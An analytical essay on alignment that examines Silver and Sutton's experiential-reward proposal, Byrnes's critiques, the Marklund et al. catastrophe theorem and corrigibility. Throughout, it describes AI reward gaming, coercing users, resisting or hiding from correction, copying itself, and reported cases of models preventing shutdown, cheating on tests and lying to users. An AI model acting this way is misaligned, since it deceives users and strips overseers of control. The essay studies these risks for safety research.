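For a correction to prevent harm, someone has to notice the harm in time. The harm done before a correction is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the delay. In the earlier example of an assistant with three weights, the user lost an hour of sleep a night because of late runs. The first low score came after four weeks, and testing the weights took another 24 weeks, so the user could lose up to 196 hours of sleep before the reward changed.

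The same delay would be much more dangerous if the harm were growing. Suppose an agent is using 1% of the world's steel for paperclips when people first object, and its use doubles every week. It would need all the steel before the end of the seventh week. Even the quickest way of testing the weights, which took eight weeks, would finish too late. Silver and Sutton point out that the physical world slows progress. For example, a drug trial can't finish overnight. That would help slow an agent that needs steel, which someone has to make, but it would help less with an agent that works entirely through computers.

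For corrections to work, the harm also has to be reversible. The user can catch up on sleep, but stopping CAST, a trial of heart drugs, couldn't help the patients who had already died.

Accurate feedback is just as important. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, which shows that a developer who still controls a model can correct it quickly. But trial users had seemed to like the update, and Cursor's engineers had to find Composer's excessive questions through their own monitoring. In both cases, the feedback meant to guide the model had not revealed the problem. A scheme that adjusted the reward automatically from users' satisfaction would have relied on that feedback alone.

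Finally, the agent has to let people change its reward, and this is the assumption that critics doubt most.

### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agreed with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future AI will learn mainly by reinforcement, but argued that their plan for steering it would fail. He expects the plan to produce an agent that cooperates only while cooperation serves its own ends.

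He described how a very capable agent could game each proposed signal. It could take the step tracker from its user and attach it to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. An agent rewarded for a Spanish exam result could bribe or threaten the examiner. It might also steal money around the world in case the money helped with teaching Spanish.

Silver said on a podcast that a system could respond to people's signs of distress by choosing a different combination of signals, though he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replied that a powerful agent could force people to show happiness, or alter them to make them show it. He has the same objection to the footnote in which human feedback is the agent's only real reward.

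He then turned to the two-level scheme. As he understands it, a small learning system inside the reward function would choose weights for perhaps 100 real-world signals, guided by a user who presses "good" and "bad" buttons. He qualifies this reading with "a big 'if'" because the original description is vague. He argues that a clever way of choosing the weights doesn't help if every possible set of them would make a powerful agent behave dangerously.

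This argument is good for an agent that can imprison its user, because almost any weight on steps or sleep then makes some kind of coercion worthwhile. It is much weaker for an assistant that can only send messages. In the earlier example, a higher weight on sleep moved the user's runs to lunchtime, which was an improvement. Silver and Sutton's reward function could also do more than weight 100 signals, since it takes in all of the agent's interactions and might learn to penalise coercion directly. Byrnes expects any such addition to change the form of the gaming without ending it. He challenges readers to write down a reward function so that he can show how to game it, but this doesn't prove that every reward function can be gamed.

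His objection to trial and error doesn't depend on the details of the reward. In trial and error, developers train an agent and see what it does. If they don't like the result, they switch it off, change the reward and try again. For example, an agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners learned to collect points by going in circles while on fire. Its developers could respond by adding rewards for passing certain places along the course.

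Byrnes thinks this method works well today and will keep working for some time. It fails once an agent can plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle and plan around it, as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. Such an agent might hide its intentions or copy itself to another computer. An earlier, clumsier agent might try this and get caught, but Byrnes expects developers to train the behaviour away and conclude that they have solved the problem. If he is right, a long record of successful corrections is weak evidence that the next one will work.

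How worrying this is may depend on where the agent's behaviour comes from. Byrnes accepts that a language model's kindness is usually some evidence of good behaviour, because the model learned it from human text. He doesn't extend this to agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from rewards. A reader of his later essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) suggested that a model built on human imitation might keep human-like goals as reinforcement learning made it more capable. Silver and Sutton want to combine reinforcement learning with the breadth of language models, but they don't say how much of the agent's behaviour would come from each.

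### Whether gaming would hold agents back

In the comments on Byrnes's 2025 essay, a reader suggested that gaming the reward might limit an AI's capabilities as well as its safety. An AI that learned to write convincing papers with false results wouldn't make much progress in AI research. If so, companies would have to solve much of this problem before they could build anything very dangerous.

Byrnes answered by imagining a reward button. A person tells the agent to earn $1 billion and presses the button only after the money has arrived and they are sure they won't regret it. This is the strictest form of hindsight feedback, and an agent would gain little from work that only looked good. The agent would have to learn from very rare rewards, but Byrnes thinks any AI with general human-level abilities will be able to do that. He expects the button to produce profitable agents until one can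 seize it.

The button would work badly for research on AI safety. Experts in that field have disagreed for years, so people can evidently find wrong arguments convincing, and an agent could earn its reward by persuading them of something wrong. The reader thought that checking such work is easier than Byrnes supposes, and that it would be a very hopeful sign if an agent could seize the button and didn't. Byrnes agreed about the hopeful sign, but he was describing a period in which agents can't seize the button yet, so their good behaviour isn't evidence of what they would do if they could.

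Byrnes accepts Silver and Sutton's assumption that the agent never stops learning, which helps their case because each unfamiliar situation then becomes part of the agent's experience and corrects its estimates. He sees two exceptions: actions that nobody can undo, and situations that the agent deliberately avoids. The dispute is therefore mainly about how many of the important errors fall under these exceptions.

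### How Sutton has responded

Sutton had replied to Byrnes on X by April 25, 2025, and Byrnes answered in a thread. Sutton's other public remarks concern the fear of AI more than the design of rewards. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked whether the threat comes from the AIs, which "don't even exist yet", or from people's tendency to fear an unfamiliar other. Byrnes answers that Sutton's own paper discusses agents nobody has built, so people can also reason about what those agents' rewards would lead to.

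In September 2025, Sutton told a conference in Shanghai that certain organisations and people stoke an exaggerated fear of AI because they benefit from it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton argued at a 2023 event in Toronto that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced agents autonomy. Someone who holds that view might not want users to be able to correct an agent for ever. But the safety argument in the 2025 paper relies on correction, and Sutton does not explain in either set of remarks how to keep correction working.

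### A theorem about fixed rewards

Byrnes gave examples of reward gaming and invited readers to find a reward without such flaws. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to prove that finding one would take an impractical amount of information. They call an objective "consequentialist" if it scores only outcomes, as grounded rewards do, and "deontological" if it scores the agent's actions directly.

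An outcome, o, is everything that the agent will observe. The true reward r*(o), between −1 and 1, represents what the designer wants, and the agent maximises a proxy, r̂(o). Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance:

- The contemporary value, V₀, is the best average true reward from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or the designer's wishes. A robot controlled by a random neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
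- The primordial value, V̄, is the best average true reward when a highly capable agent maximises a reward function chosen in the same ignorance. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world into something that people couldn't live in.

The true reward in the second case has a standard deviation of σ̄. An average true reward below the safety threshold, V†, counts as catastrophic. This threshold lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

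One example is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because safety systems shut down part of the grid, so the agent loosens the safety limits and then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. An incompetent agent could hardly get a change accepted, and would be even less likely to cause a blackout across the grid.

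Theorem 1 gives the least information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left side is measured in bits. The attainability, p, is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about one exact outcome if it tried, taken for the easiest outcome. The function D measures how far apart two probabilities are:

D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

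If the safety threshold is 0.5 and the baseline term, V̄ + σ̄/2, is 0.01, then D = 0.5 log₂ 50 + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. The proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits if attainability is one in a million, and at least 2.3 trillion if it is one in a trillion.

A simple case shows where the multiplication comes from. Suppose there are a million groups of outcomes and only one group will turn out to be attainable, but the designer has to write the reward before anyone knows which. The agent will later choose the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group, so the designer needs good outcomes to rank first across the groups. If only 1% of outcomes are good and the top one should be good half the time, that takes at least 2.33 bits per group.

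The smaller total, 2.3 million bits, fits in a file of about 290 kilobytes and is no obstacle. The larger total would fill about 290 gigabytes. Since a choice between two options conveys at most one bit, collecting that much through comparisons would require about 290 comparisons from every person alive. Human writing also contains information about what people want, and a reward based on a language model can draw on it, though nobody knows how many relevant bits that adds. The theorem is therefore alarming only if attainability is extremely low.

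### How much the assumptions matter

The theorem assumes that the designer's wishes are unrelated to what is attainable, and that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent of each other. Knowing that the user is happy with a resting heart rate of 60 then wouldn't help predict whether they would be happy with 61. Real preferences aren't like that, and a reward that generalises from one case to similar ones needs much less information.

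Marklund and colleagues partly address this with a second theorem, which groups outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and the rewards of different cells are unrelated. The bound keeps the same form, but p becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in the cell that is easiest to reach. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. In the extreme case, the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, so reaching the cell is no easier than reaching a single outcome in it.

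The opposite extreme gives a completely different answer. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

With the other numbers unchanged, the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to less than 4. The bound is only a minimum, so 4 bits may not be enough. A goal such as "the user is healthy next year" covers a huge number of exact outcomes, and if one becomes impossible, another may still be achievable. Real goals probably lie between the extremes, but the theorem doesn't determine where.

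### Why a weaker agent can be safe and useful

Both theorems assume an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for its proxy. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a less capable agent can do better than an ignorant one, even when its proxy contains very little information. They call this Goldilocks' law. Their weaker agent chooses probabilities P for its possible policies by maximising

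λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P ‖ P₀),

where P₀ gives equal probability to the policies that look best in advance, D now measures the distance between two whole sets of probabilities, and λ is the optimisation pressure. The result is to multiply each policy's original probability by e^(λr̂), with r̂ here the policy's expected proxy reward, and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

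Suppose a million plans look equally good in advance. Half are really worth 0.6 and have a proxy reward of 1. The others are worth 0.4 and have a proxy reward of 0, except for one terrible plan that is worth −1 but has a proxy reward of 10.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of the terrible plan | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.53 |
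| 2 | 99.1% | −0.99 |

A little pressure moves the agent towards the better half of the plans, but too much leads it to the terrible one. The best average in the table comes with a 1.2% chance of disaster, so a designer who looked only at averages might choose too much pressure. The theorem proves that some useful amount exists, provided that the plans that look equally good differ in true reward. It doesn't give a way to find that amount without knowing the true reward.

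Developers already limit optimisation pressure by penalising a model for moving away from its original version or by stopping its training early. Silver and Sutton's agents would keep learning for years, so developers couldn't stop their training early. Byrnes also considers limiting the agent to a short-term goal, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour. He thinks this might remove the agent's incentive to take control of people, but only by giving up the long-term planning that made the proposal attractive.

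### What changes when the reward can be updated

The theorems cover rewards that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. Silver and Sutton's reward would change afterwards, so the theorems don't settle their dispute with Byrnes. Marklund and colleagues say that continual updating should do better than a fixed reward. With updating, the designer could react to what the agent does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it isn't sure of and learn about the designer's wishes from the environment. Marklund and colleagues leave open when updating would prevent a catastrophe.

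The case with a million groups shows how much updating might help. A designer who can wait to see which group is attainable has to find a good outcome only in that group, so the minimum falls from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits.

But it matters how the designer supplies those bits. If the agent tries an outcome and waits for a complaint, its first attempt has a 99% chance of being bad. That may be acceptable when the outcome is a tiring run, but a second attempt may be useless if the outcome is a blackout or a death. The agent could instead describe outcomes and ask about them before acting. After 69 yes-or-no questions, it would have an even chance of having found a good outcome.

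Those answers would be human prejudgements, because the user would give them before seeing any consequences. They would be only as good as the user's foresight and the honesty of the agent's descriptions. Feedback after the event can improve a reward when mistakes are small and reversible, but someone has to rule out irreversible mistakes in advance. This limits how far grounded rewards can replace prejudgement, and is also why MONA relies on approval before the outcome.

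### Whether an agent would accept correction

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people change its goals or switch it off. An agent that plans ahead may have a reason to resist such changes. Suppose an assistant's reward is its user's daily step count. It expects 9,000 steps a day if nothing changes, and 7,000 if the user complains and someone adds sleep to the reward. Under its current reward, preventing the complaint is worth 2,000 steps a day. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent's world model could predict future dialogue with its user, so the assistant might well predict the complaint.

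An agent has a stronger incentive to resist correction if designers guard against reward tampering by making it judge its plans with its current reward function, because it then counts even a legitimate correction as a loss. An agent that cared about whatever reward it received in future would welcome some corrections, but mainly those that made its reward easier to earn.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), Byrnes calls resistance to correction a very strong default, but not an inevitable one. For example, a man who has spent years on a disarmament project would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. But people often welcome changes in what they want as they get older, so an agent might have other desires that lead it to accept correction. An agent could also resist without fighting anyone, by avoiding any situation that would change its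 goals, just as Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted.

Stopping the updates to an agent's desires doesn't solve the problem either. Byrnes argues that the more closely training fits those desires to the reward, the better the agent becomes at exploiting the reward's errors. If designers stop sooner, the agent's desires depend on which experiences happened to come first and may generalize poorly to new situations.

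In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the agent treats the user's reward as unknown and learns about it from the user. This can give it a reason to accept correction. Suppose the agent believes that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead without asking is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Letting the user decide is worth 6 on average if they always judge correctly. If they judge wrongly with probability q, it is worth 6 − 10q, which is better than going ahead if q is below 0.4.

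The incentive to ask shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.8 and letting the user decide is worth 9.9 − 10q, so it gains from asking only if the user makes fewer than one mistake in a hundred. If the agent's confidence is justified, it loses little by not asking. But if it has misunderstood what the user wants, it will be especially inclined to ignore the user when it most needs correcting.

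Byrnes's own ideas, collected in *Reward Function Design* (December 2025), include an agent that gives each plan two scores, one for how well it achieves the goal and one for whether people stay in control while the agent carries it out. The second score has to cover the whole plan, because an agent judged only on whether people ended up in control could take control away and give it back later. Since this score is about how the agent acts, no measurement of the final outcome could replace it.

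Byrnes also distinguishes rewards that depend only on visible behaviour from those that depend on what the agent is thinking. A penalty for lying that applies only when someone detects the lie is in effect a penalty for getting caught. He suspects people avoid some harmful acts even in secret because the thought of someone suffering is unpleasant, and he hopes designers could build something similar. Such a reward would require a reliable way to read the agent's thoughts, and it wouldn't be grounded in the consequences of its actions. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he says there is still no good solution and the field needs new ideas.

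Experiments so far test only parts of the problem. According to Jack Clark, Palisade Research reported that AI models had prevented their own shutdown despite explicit instructions. In *ImpossibleBench*, letting models stop and ask for a person reduced cheating much more for GPT-5 than for Claude Opus 4.1. So models differ in how willing they are to hand a problem back to people, and instructions alone don't guarantee that they will.

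The chatbot that learned to lie to simulated users about failed bookings is closer to Silver and Sutton's scheme, because it learned from the same users whose complaints should have corrected it. Training reinforced the lying because hiding the error earned better ratings, so the chatbot didn't need a long-term plan to avoid correction.
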